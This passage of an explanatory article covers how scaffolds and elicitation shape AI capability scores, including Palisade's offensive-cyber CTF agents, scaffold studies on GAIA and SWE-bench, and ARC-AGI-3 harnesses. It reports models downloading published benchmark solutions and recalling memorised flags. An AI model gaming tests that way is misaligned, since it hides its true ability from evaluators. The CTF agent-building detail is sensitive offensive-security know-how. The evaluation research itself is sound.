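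| Tasks solved | 24 of 81 | 72 of 100 | 81 of 85 |

The figure of one attempt for EnIGMA comes from *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which lists it among tests without repeated attempts.

Palisade left out 15 of the 100 puzzles. Twelve needed unavailable online resources, two required the model to see images, and one relied on a website that had since changed. Palisade says DeepMind left out the same 15 and seven more. That would leave 78 puzzles rather than 81, so one of these numbers must be wrong, but the difference is too small to matter much.

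### What Palisade changed

Palisade started with the benchmark's own simple agent, which allowed the model ten commands per puzzle and showed it only the last five commands with their results, each cut to 500 characters. Based on the logs, Palisade made several fixes. It showed the model its full history and up to 3,500 characters of each result. It added two turns, because the agent often found a flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. It installed missing software that the model had tried to use. It also made GPT-4o reply in a fixed format so that the scaffold could reliably read its commands.

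The team then tried different ways of choosing the next command. Having the model look at the available files and write a plan first worked better than the original agent. ReAct, which has the model write out its thoughts, worked better still and solved 83% of the puzzles with GPT-4o. The final agent combined ReAct with one planning step by o1-preview, and had 30 turns and five attempts per puzzle. Palisade also built a more elaborate agent that tried five commands at each turn and kept the two most promising results. It did no better, and repeated attempts with the simpler agent helped more.

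To find out which parts mattered, Palisade changed one feature of the final agent at a time.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No added software | 78 |
| Ten-second limit on each command instead of five minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No fixed reply format | 73 |
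| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 |

Apart from the switch to a smaller model, the fixed reply format made the biggest difference. METR would probably classify most of those eight failures as spurious. The smaller differences could be luck, because Palisade's agents sometimes solved a puzzle once and failed it on the next try with the same settings. The table leaves out the written thoughts, which Palisade considered its most significant improvement but did not remove in this experiment.

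### How much of the rise came from the set-up

Palisade's results for GPT-4o give the clearest answer, because the model stays the same.

| Set-up for GPT-4o | Attempts | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1 | 26 |
| Original agent | 10 | 43 |
| Palisade's agent, GPT-4o only | 5 | 79 |
| Palisade's agent, o1-preview writes the plan | 5 | 81 |

Repeated attempts let the agent solve 17 more tasks. The better set-up added another 36, even though the agent had half as many attempts, and help from o1-preview added only two. The original agent had therefore badly under-elicited GPT-4o, and most of the model's improvement came from the better set-up rather than from repetition.

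*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) later summarised this work as a rise from 40% to 92% for GPT-4o in five weeks. But the 40% was GPT-4's score from 2023, and GPT-4o started at about 30%.

The smaller set of tasks also raises scores relative to earlier results. When Palisade reran the original agent, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks on its first attempt, as many as in 2023, but that is 47% of 85 tasks rather than 40% of 100.

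For the same reason, EnIGMA may have been closer to Palisade than 72% against 95% suggests. On the 85 tasks that Palisade kept, EnIGMA solved between 57 (67%), if it solved all 15 of the others, and 72 (85%), if it solved none of them. The higher figure is more likely if the missing online resources were already unavailable when EnIGMA ran. Palisade would then have been ahead by nine tasks, with five attempts to EnIGMA's one. GPT-4 had solved 13 more tasks in the original agent when given ten attempts, so the extra attempts alone might explain the difference. Palisade showed that a simple agent could get a very high score, but not that its agent was better than EnIGMA with the same number of attempts.

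DeepMind's 29% is harder to interpret because Palisade tested only OpenAI's models. Google's later results suggest that newer models can explain much of the rise. *Gemma 2* (2024), a Google report published a month before EnIGMA, gives scores on 76 of the puzzles. Gemini 1.0 Ultra solved 28 (37%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62 (82%). The report cites DeepMind's earlier paper for the method, so the set-up was probably similar. If so, the newer model scored 45 percentage points higher without Palisade's changes. Gemini 1.0 may also have been under-elicited, but we can't tell by how much from GPT-4o's improvement.

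A test by OpenAI also points to under-elicitation, though less clearly. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved only 19% of OpenAI's own high-school-level hacking tasks. It had ten attempts, 30 rounds of tool use and the same security-focused version of Linux that Palisade used. It often stuck with a failed strategy or filled its context by printing large files. Palisade's limit on the length of each result would have prevented some of the overfilling. But GPT-4o solved half of the InterCode puzzles in ten attempts even with the original agent, so OpenAI's tasks were probably harder.

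The model may also have memorized some of the answers. Palisade became suspicious when an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo guessed flags that belonged to other puzzles. Palisade then asked an agent to submit flags without solving anything, and the agent got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, so Palisade thought the puzzles might simply be easy. If the final agent solved all nine, excluding them leaves its score at 72 of 76, which is still 95%. This check would not detect a model that had memorized how to solve a puzzle but not the flag itself. Palisade thought OpenAI's training data probably included part of the benchmark, and that this might explain why GPT models began ahead of Gemini.

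Palisade also tuned its agent on the 85 puzzles it used for the final score, so some of the gain may not carry over to new ones. Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting 90 of the puzzles into 54 for development and 36 for testing. They used one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and let it improve its own prompts and scaffold, train on its own successes, take more turns or try again. Eight hours of computing on one advanced chip raised its success rate on the test puzzles by more than 40% relative to the starting agent. This gain is much smaller than GPT-4o's threefold rise, but it confirms that changes after training can help on puzzles the team did not use for tuning.

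Whether repeated attempts should count depends on what the score is for. *InterCode* (2023) argues that neither people nor agents can usually solve such puzzles on the first try. Wei and colleagues add that an attacker can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked, and can repeat it freely on a private copy of the target. But a live system may react to failures and block further attempts. The score after five attempts is therefore a better guide to attacks on a private copy than to attacks on a live system.

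### A plain agent as the control

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, propose a rule for separating these explanations. Anyone who claims that a new security scaffold helps should compare it with a strong general-purpose coding agent that uses the same model and a similar budget. Otherwise, a gain from a newer model can look like a gain from the scaffold.

They applied the rule to XBOW, a benchmark of 104 web-security tasks. They first ran GPT-5 through the benchmark twice in each of three ordinary coding agents. Codex solved 70 tasks each time, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. Two prompts written for security work lowered Codex's average to 61 and 64 tasks. They then compared plain Codex with the published scores of two specialised scaffolds.

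| Specialised scaffold | Model | Published score (%) | Codex, average pass (%) | Codex, solved in either pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9 | 67.3 | 77.9 |
| PentestGPT V2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.5 |

The specialised scaffolds led plain Codex by 9.6 and 5.2 points, but Codex overtook both when given a second attempt. The size of the lead also depends on which plain agent is used for comparison. MAPTA's lead would have been 27 points over Pi, which averaged 50%.

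Both leads could be due to chance. If the results were independent, the margin of error on the 9.6-point difference would be about 10 points. Dhakal and colleagues also didn't rerun the specialised scaffolds, and they had to repair about 40 of the tasks, so the tests were not identical. Their results for newer models are clearer. Plain Codex rose to 92.3% with GPT-5.5, slightly above the 91% that PentestGPT V2 had reported with Opus 4.5. But the plain agent had a different and newer model, so we can't conclude from those two numbers alone that the specialised parts were useless.

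Palisade's experiments with GPT-4o follow most of this rule because they compare a simple agent and a tuned one on the same model, but the comparison between the scores of 29%, 72% and 95% doesn't follow it.

### Buying effort from outside teams

By 2025 Palisade had begun to doubt that any single team could elicit a model well enough. Petrov and Volkov proposed paying outsiders to compete at eliciting models' best performance. They held *AI vs. Humans* on 14–16 March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests. Teams had 48 hours to solve 20 new challenges, and the prize money was $7,500. Palisade chose challenges that agents could solve without contacting other machines, and set the difficulty so that its own ReAct agent would solve about half.

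New challenges have an advantage over an old benchmark. Models may have seen older puzzles in training, and agents with web search may find published solutions, according to *CTFusion* (2026), which also tests agents in live contests.

Recruitment was difficult. Palisade invited nine security start-ups, three groups of researchers and two leading AI companies, but only one group of researchers and one AI company accepted. A start-up and several individuals came forward without an invitation. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge, including six AI teams.

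| Agent | Challenges solved (of 20) | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade, Claude Code | 19 | 21 |
| FCT | 19 | 30 |
| Imperturbable | 19 | 33 |
| Cyagent | 18 | 34 |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | 65 |
| Palisade, ReAct with planning | 14 | 66 |

The outside teams did much better than the agent Palisade had used to set the difficulty. A laboratory that relied on that agent would have reported 14 out of 20 and missed five challenges that other set-ups could solve. But Palisade's second entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of contest, matched the best outsider's score. Speed decided the ranking among teams with equal scores. The contest showed that Palisade's older scaffold was weak, but not that outsiders could do better than Palisade's best attempt. The contest was also too easy to show which of the top four was best, and Petrov and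 Volkov don't list the models behind the entries.

More hours of work didn't lead to a better score either. The start-up behind CAI had spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold. Imperturbable spent 17 hours, mostly adjusting prompts for Claude Code and a modified version of EnIGMA, and solved the same number of challenges. The organiser paid only $7,500 in prizes, but the full cost of the contest was higher because the entrants paid for most of the work. At an assumed $100 an hour, CAI's development would have cost $50,000, nearly seven times the prize fund.

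The rules on human help may have been loose. Palisade described the agents as fully autonomous, but *CAI* (2025), the winning team's account, describes the team's set-up as "mostly autonomous" with minimal human supervision. CAI was active for only three hours and won $750.

A second contest a week later gave stronger evidence for using outside teams. *Cyber Apocalypse*, an annual Hack The Box event, had 8,129 registered teams and 62 challenges, which were more varied than those in the first contest. Palisade invited the AI teams from the first contest, but only CAI took part. CAI solved 20 challenges and came 859th, in roughly the top tenth. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two.

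Palisade had not designed its scaffold to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. With Palisade's best agent alone, measured AI performance would have been 8%, compared with CAI's 32%. An outside team was useful because it had not made the same omission. But one outside entrant is little evidence of what a large open market would find.

Later in 2025 Palisade tried very little elicitation. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) used GPT-5 to compete in three demanding live contests. They either pasted the challenges into ChatGPT with a one-paragraph prompt or used Codex. When ChatGPT gave a wrong solution, they showed it the error message and it corrected itself. GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest contest, between teams ranked third and seventh in the world, and ahead of about 90% of teams in the other two. A newer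 model could thus compete with experts without 500 hours of scaffold development. The team didn't also enter a specially tuned agent, so they couldn't tell how many more challenges GPT-5 might have solved with one.

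## The same model in different scaffolds

In Palisade's contests each team chose both its model and its scaffold, so the results can't show how much either contributed. A cleaner experiment is to test one model on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Researchers who did this in 2026 found widely different effects. One measured a difference of 28 percentage points between scaffolds, while others found differences too small to distinguish from chance.

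### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, at three levels of difficulty. Most require browsing the web, reading files or reasoning in several steps. For one Level 2 question, the assistant has to find the last word before the second chorus of the fifth single from Michael Jackson's sixth studio album.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran each of five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions with public answers, 53 from Level 1 and 86 from Level 2. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from strongest to weakest), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ReAct was the usual loop of thoughts and commands. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model made a plan, carried it out with tools, and then judged the answer and either accepted it or asked for more work. In the planner-executor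 scaffold, the model wrote a plan without using any tools and then started afresh with the plan in its prompt.

The design included 6,255 runs, with three attempts at each question, and 5,907 of them finished without a technical error. Starace registered the hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance pattern in the results as a prediction.

The main measure is the scaffold gap, a model's accuracy in its best scaffold minus its accuracy in its worst. At Level 2, Opus 4.7 got 144 of 258 attempts right in ReAct (55.8%), 180 of 258 with the planner-actor-rater (69.8%) and 169 of 258 with the planner-executor (65.5%). Its scaffold gap is 14.0 percentage points.

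That calculation counts every crashed run as a wrong answer. A software defect caused many of the crashes, and Starace's headline figure of 28 points leaves those runs out. The table gives the gaps with and without them.

| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, without defective runs | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, without defective runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
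| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A gap calculated this way can't be negative, and luck alone will make it larger than zero. If GPT-5.5 were equally good in all three scaffolds, its gap would still average about four points. Its measured gaps of four and six are therefore little evidence that the scaffold matters for this model. The largest gaps in the table are much larger than luck would produce.

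Starace predicted that at least one model's Level 1 scores would differ by at least 10 points between scaffolds, and Haiku's did. Haiku answered 46% of the Level 1 questions correctly in both ReAct and the planner-actor-rater, but the planner-executor hurt its performance, lowering its score to 23%.

Another prediction was that the three leading models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5, would have smaller gaps than Sonnet and Haiku, because a more capable model should cope better with a poor set-up. Without the defective runs, Anthropic's models fit this pattern at Level 1, where the gaps are 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, depended most on its scaffold. Starace rejected the prediction. Opus answered most of the easier questions correctly in any scaffold, so it may have had little room to improve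 on them and more on the harder ones.

The rejection depends heavily on Opus. Without the defective runs, the average Level 2 gap is 17 points for the three leading models and 24 for the other two, and GPT-5.5 has the smallest gap. If the crashes count as wrong answers, Haiku's gap is larger than Opus's. The study gives good reason not to assume that a strong model needs little elicitation, but it doesn't rule out a weaker tendency for stronger models to need less.

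### What the 28 points contain

Partway through the experiment, Anthropic's servers began to return a new error code for some web pages they couldn't fetch, and Anthropic's Python library didn't recognise it. Starace patched the library, but some runs still ended early. The defect affected only Anthropic's models, and only in the two scaffolds with a planner. For Opus at Level 2, it spoiled 43 of the 258 planner-actor-rater runs and 53 of the planner-executor runs.

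If we leave those runs out, Opus's accuracy with the planner-actor-rater is 180 out of 215, or 83.7%. ReAct stays at 55.8%, so the gap doubles from 14 points to 28. This assumes that the spoiled runs would have gone as well as the rest, which is probably too generous. The error tended to occur after the software had removed earlier web addresses from the model's context to save space, which happens in long runs, and these are more common on hard questions. If half of the 43 spoiled runs would have succeeded, the gap would be 22 points. The 14-point figure assumes that all 43 would have failed, which is too pessimistic, so the true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

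The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser but no search tool or text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and an editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools, so only the two scaffolds with a planner can be compared cleanly.

| Model, Level 2 without defective runs | ReAct (% correct) | Planner-actor-rater (% correct) | Planner-executor (% correct) |
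|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus's scores in the two scaffolds with the same tools are just over one point apart, so most of its 28-point gap may come from the search tool rather than from planning or rating. Agents in ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per Level 2 question, compared with nine and six in the other scaffolds, as one would expect if they had to find information by clicking through pages. An evaluator who forgets a search tool has under-elicited the model, but the gap is weak evidence about how to organise the loop. The results for Haiku and Gemini are better evidence. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the planner-actor-rater than with the planner-executor, whereas Gemini scored 11 points lower.

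Starace planned to leave the models' reasoning on but switched it off because the costs were unpredictable. A separate planning step may add less to a model that already reasons at length before it acts, so the gaps could differ in normal use. Starace was the only author, and had to patch two software libraries and rerun many failed attempts. The code and logs are public, and the paper lists its departures from the registered plan, so others can check the work. Even on the cautious count, Opus did clearly better with the planner-actor-rater than with ReAct, by 14 points with a margin of error of about eight, though the size and cause of the effect are much less certain.

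### Coding agents with similar scores and different costs

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, which tests agents at a command line. The scaffolds had nearly the same instructions, and each run had a 15-minute limit. Besides the success rate, Vats and Golev calculated tokens per solved task, the total used in all 50 runs divided by the number of tasks solved.

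| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus (% solved) | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5 (% solved) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 28,000 | 38 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50 | 841,000 | 46 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50 | 1,148,000 | 46 | 1,547,000 |

With either model, the scaffolds' success rates are within eight points of each other, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task. If both figures are right, a developer who chose a scaffold by its score alone could pay for about 40 times as many tokens per solved task and gain at most eight points in success rate.

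Both figures are uncertain. The paper's breakdown of failures gives slightly different numbers of solved tasks for four of the six combinations, and by those numbers the largest difference is ten points rather than eight. The token figure for Goose looks too low at about 750 tokens per turn, because Goose loads a list of the project's files at the start and a scaffold normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Goose reported only a total, while the other two scaffolds reported the separate parts, so the totals may not cover the same things. Vats and Golev acknowledge this difference in reporting but think the ratio of 40 still holds. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals are comparable, differ by a factor of less than two.

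Later releases of a scaffold can also use more tokens without solving more tasks. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's programming scaffold, with one fixed Qwen model. They ran each release twice on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. The success rate ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant trend, and one of the earliest releases scored highest. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

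For example, one update rewrote the code search tools and changed how the scaffold presents their results to the model. Token use rose by 52%, while the success rate stayed at 26%. The update had passed all the project's automatic checks, because none of them measured how well the agent worked.

Much of the 16-point range between the best and worst releases is probably luck. The same release had different outcomes in its two runs on 12.3% of the tasks. With that much variation, 35 equally good releases would typically spread over about 10 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues instead take the agreement on the other 87.7% as proof that the changes between releases are real. Some probably are, but a five-point gain from one release to the next is weak evidence of progress.

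The test may also be unfair to the later releases. Each task had a ten-minute limit, which penalises scaffolds that make the model work longer, and Alibaba may have tuned the later releases for newer models. Even so, the result gives evaluators reason not to assume that the latest version of a scaffold brings out a model's best performance.

### How much a rerun changes

None of these studies was designed to separate a small scaffold effect from ordinary variation between runs. For *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same scaffold and compared the effect of switching scaffolds with the change between those repeated runs. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. They blocked internet access after finding that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published solution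 in 71% of early runs.

On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, and so did running the same scaffold again. Four of the models also attempted most of the other tasks in the benchmark, which allowed more precise comparisons. Liu and Han could rule out a difference of more than five points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds. Claude Code led mini-SWE-agent by an average of only 0.2 points across the four models, although it sends far more text to the model at each step.

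Two models were exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other scaffolds, apparently because some of its responses hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. A developer who had tested only one of these models could have concluded that OpenCode hurts performance or that it helps, depending on the model.

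These results also show that small tests can miss real differences. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a true difference of about a dozen points would be statistically significant only half the time. Vats and Golev had 50 tasks and one run of each, so they couldn't have reliably detected a difference of eight points, and their result doesn't show that the scaffolds were equally good.

The costs differed more than the scores, but by far less than a factor of 40. For some models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for one it cost three to four times as much.

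### A richer scaffold that lowered the score

A scaffold with more features can also do worse than a plain one. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office work, such as finding exam dates in emails and on a course website and entering them in a spreadsheet. Adding more courses, messages and products gave the agent more text to get through while the instructions stayed the same. Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct scaffold solved 96% of the tasks with 8,000 tokens of material but only 34% with 128,000.

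At the longer length, Zeng and colleagues also ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Agent, Anthropic's scaffold for building agents. Like Claude Code, it lets the model start copies of itself, called subagents, and it can summarise earlier text. The score fell to 26.7%. The model often started many subagents at once, but in some tasks it didn't give them the tools they needed, so they returned nothing useful. The model then had to do the work itself with much of its context already full, and it eventually made up some details.

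Adding programmatic tool calling did help. The model writes a short program that calls several tools and returns only the final result, which keeps long intermediate results out of its context. The score rose to 40% with Zeng and colleagues' own version and to 49.3% with Anthropic's, which they suspect is closer to the scaffold in which the company trained Claude.

Each score comes from 75 tasks, so the drop from 34% to 26.7% could be chance. The difference of almost 23 points between two Anthropic products is harder to attribute to chance. An evaluator who used "Anthropic's scaffold" could have gotten either product's score.

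The same scaffold feature can also help one model and harm another. When the scaffold showed the model how much context it had left after every tool call, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, but the score of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 10.7% to 4.0%.

### Why the gaps differ so much

Missing or broken scaffold parts are the most convincing explanation for the large gaps. ReAct had no search tool on GAIA, and OpenCode cut off Qwen's responses. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case from another comparison, in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Coding scaffolds rarely lack anything essential, because a model with a command line can search, edit and test code without other tools. This would explain why mini-SWE-agent performs about as well as Claude Code.

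The type of task probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of software work other than fixing reported bugs, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did notably better in Codex and Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, and made about 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls. A fuller scaffold may help when a task rewards thorough exploration. But Liu and Han also tried one model on spreadsheet editing and data analysis, and again found no clear difference between scaffolds. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the model's six runs in three scaffolds all scored between 87% and 89%.

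Training can make a model perform worse outside the scaffold it was trained on. In another experiment that Liu and Han cite, models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to a different one. This may be why GPT-5.4 did so badly in CORE-Agent and so well in Codex. But not every model has this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in Anthropic's own Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

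Noise accounts for many of the remaining differences, particularly those of a few points on about 50 tasks. The studies suggest that general scaffolds that work properly usually reach similar scores on coding tasks, as METR also found when it compared its own with Claude Code and Codex. An evaluator will probably gain more from checking that nothing is missing or broken for a particular model than from looking for the best scaffold. Starace recommends running at least one alternative scaffold, and Liu and Han recommend repeating a run unchanged. An evaluator who does both can see whether changing the scaffold affects the score by more than chance would explain.

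### What happens to published scores

A reader who sees a single published score usually can't tell whether the evaluators found a good set-up. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between low and high elicitation in its forecasts. According to Starace, it reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. A newer model that scored 50% in a good scaffold would look much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet if compared with the lower figure, but worse if compared with the higher one.

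Rankings may be more robust than scores to a change of scaffold. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga compared results from 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. According to Starace's summary, predictions of exact scores became less accurate when the scaffold changed, but the order of the agents stayed stable. This is plausible because a scaffold that lowered every model's score by 10 points would change the scores but not the order.

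The order is less reliable for models of similar ability. On GAIA's Level 2, excluding the defective runs, GPT-5.5 came first with ReAct, Opus 4.7 with the planner-actor-rater, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the planner-executor. Sonnet came fourth and Haiku last in all three. Almost any of these scaffolds can show whether Opus is better than Haiku, but which of the three leading models comes first depends on the scaffold.

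Published papers also tend to describe AI that is already out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 4,766 papers for *Frontier Lag* and measured how far the AI tested in each was behind the best available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from models' results on many benchmarks. Starace reports that the median paper was 10.85 points behind. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score has recently grown by about 15 points a year, so the median lag equals roughly nine months of progress at that rate.

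Gringras and Salahshoor call this lag a "publication elicitation gap", which differs from the elicitation gap of a single model. A paper can be far behind because its authors tested an old or cheap model, even if they elicited that model perfectly. If they tested the newest model, the paper can have no lag on the index and still understate the model's ability by 20 points because the scaffold lacked a search tool. When a paper has both problems, their effects can add up.

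## Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that makes puzzle benchmarks for AI, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in a scaffold called the Standard harness and 99.9% in one called the Provider Adapter harness. The scaffolds differ mainly in how much the model can remember from one move to the next.

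### A game without instructions

Each task in the benchmark is a small video game. The model sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by playing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 135 games. ARC Prize has published 25, uses 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps another 55 for its own competition. Both of Astra's scores are for the semi-private games.

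ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept only those that at least two people completed. It says that humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only about 48% on the public games.

The score rewards efficiency as well as success. If a typical successful person needs *h* actions for a level and the model takes *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, with a cap slightly above human efficiency. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores 1% on that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose a model matches people on the first two levels of that game, takes twice as many actions on the third, and never finishes the fourth. It scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%.

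A model that forgets how a game works wastes actions rediscovering it, and squaring the ratio lowers its score further. It may also run out of actions before it reaches the levels that count most, because ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

### What each scaffold keeps

In the Standard harness, every model gets the same short prompt and no tools. The prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so a model can leave itself notes. But models like Astra do much of their thinking in private text before they reply. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published in July after a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol, explains that ARC Prize's scaffold discarded this private text after every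 action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, while people need about 50 actions for one level of a public game.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features of the developer's own service. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, although ARC Prize can't read that reasoning. When the conversation gets long, OpenAI's compaction feature condenses it instead of cutting off the beginning.

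Suppose a model works out on its tenth move that clicking a blue square turns a wall. In the Standard harness, the model keeps this discovery only if it wrote the rule in its reply. If it replied with only the click, it has to infer the rule again from the grids, and by the sixtieth move the grids that showed the wall turning may be gone. In the Provider Adapter harness, its reasoning about the wall is still available, at least in condensed form. Cursor had a problem similar to the Standard harness's when its scaffold failed to pass private reasoning back to GPT-5-Codex.

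When OpenAI tested both features together on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also support it.

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Gap (points) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
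|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |

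The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column could easily be luck, because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run. With the adapter and the max setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

The last row is the most puzzling because the gap is still more than 61 points with reasoning set to "none", when either scaffold should have little private reasoning to keep or discard. Unless the setting leaves some hidden reasoning on, compaction or another difference between the scaffolds must matter a great deal. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, it may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the scaffold carries forward. This is a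 guess, because ARC Prize doesn't report runs with only one of the two features switched on.

### General help and help written for these games

ARC Prize chose a minimal scaffold because it feared that people would tailor scaffolds to the benchmark. To show how far such tailoring can go, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tried these on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold called the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

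Many setups fall between replayed moves and a bare prompt. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) compared four Codex-based agents on the 25 public games. All four let the model write programs, keep files and continue the same conversation. The first two are general agents that also played mazes and did command-line tasks without modification. The other two contain procedures written for ARC-AGI-3.

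| Agent | Main feature | GPT-5.5, high (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol, max (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Told to work until the task is complete | 27.6 | 89.6 |
| Stop-and-report | Told to stop and report when unsure | 34.9 | 91.0 |
| Controlled_RESET | As above, but a script restarts lost games | 45.9 | 93.3 |
| twma_v1.61 | Restarts, records sorted by level and attempt, and a required written account of the game | 53.2 | 97.9 |

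Baseline and Stop-and-report differ by one instruction. Baseline tells the model, "Continue working until you have completed your task." Stop-and-report tells it to continue only while it can proceed confidently, and otherwise to report the problem before doing anything else. The report goes to a script rather than a person, and the script sends the model back to work with a reminder of its goal and a suggestion to reread the game description if necessary.

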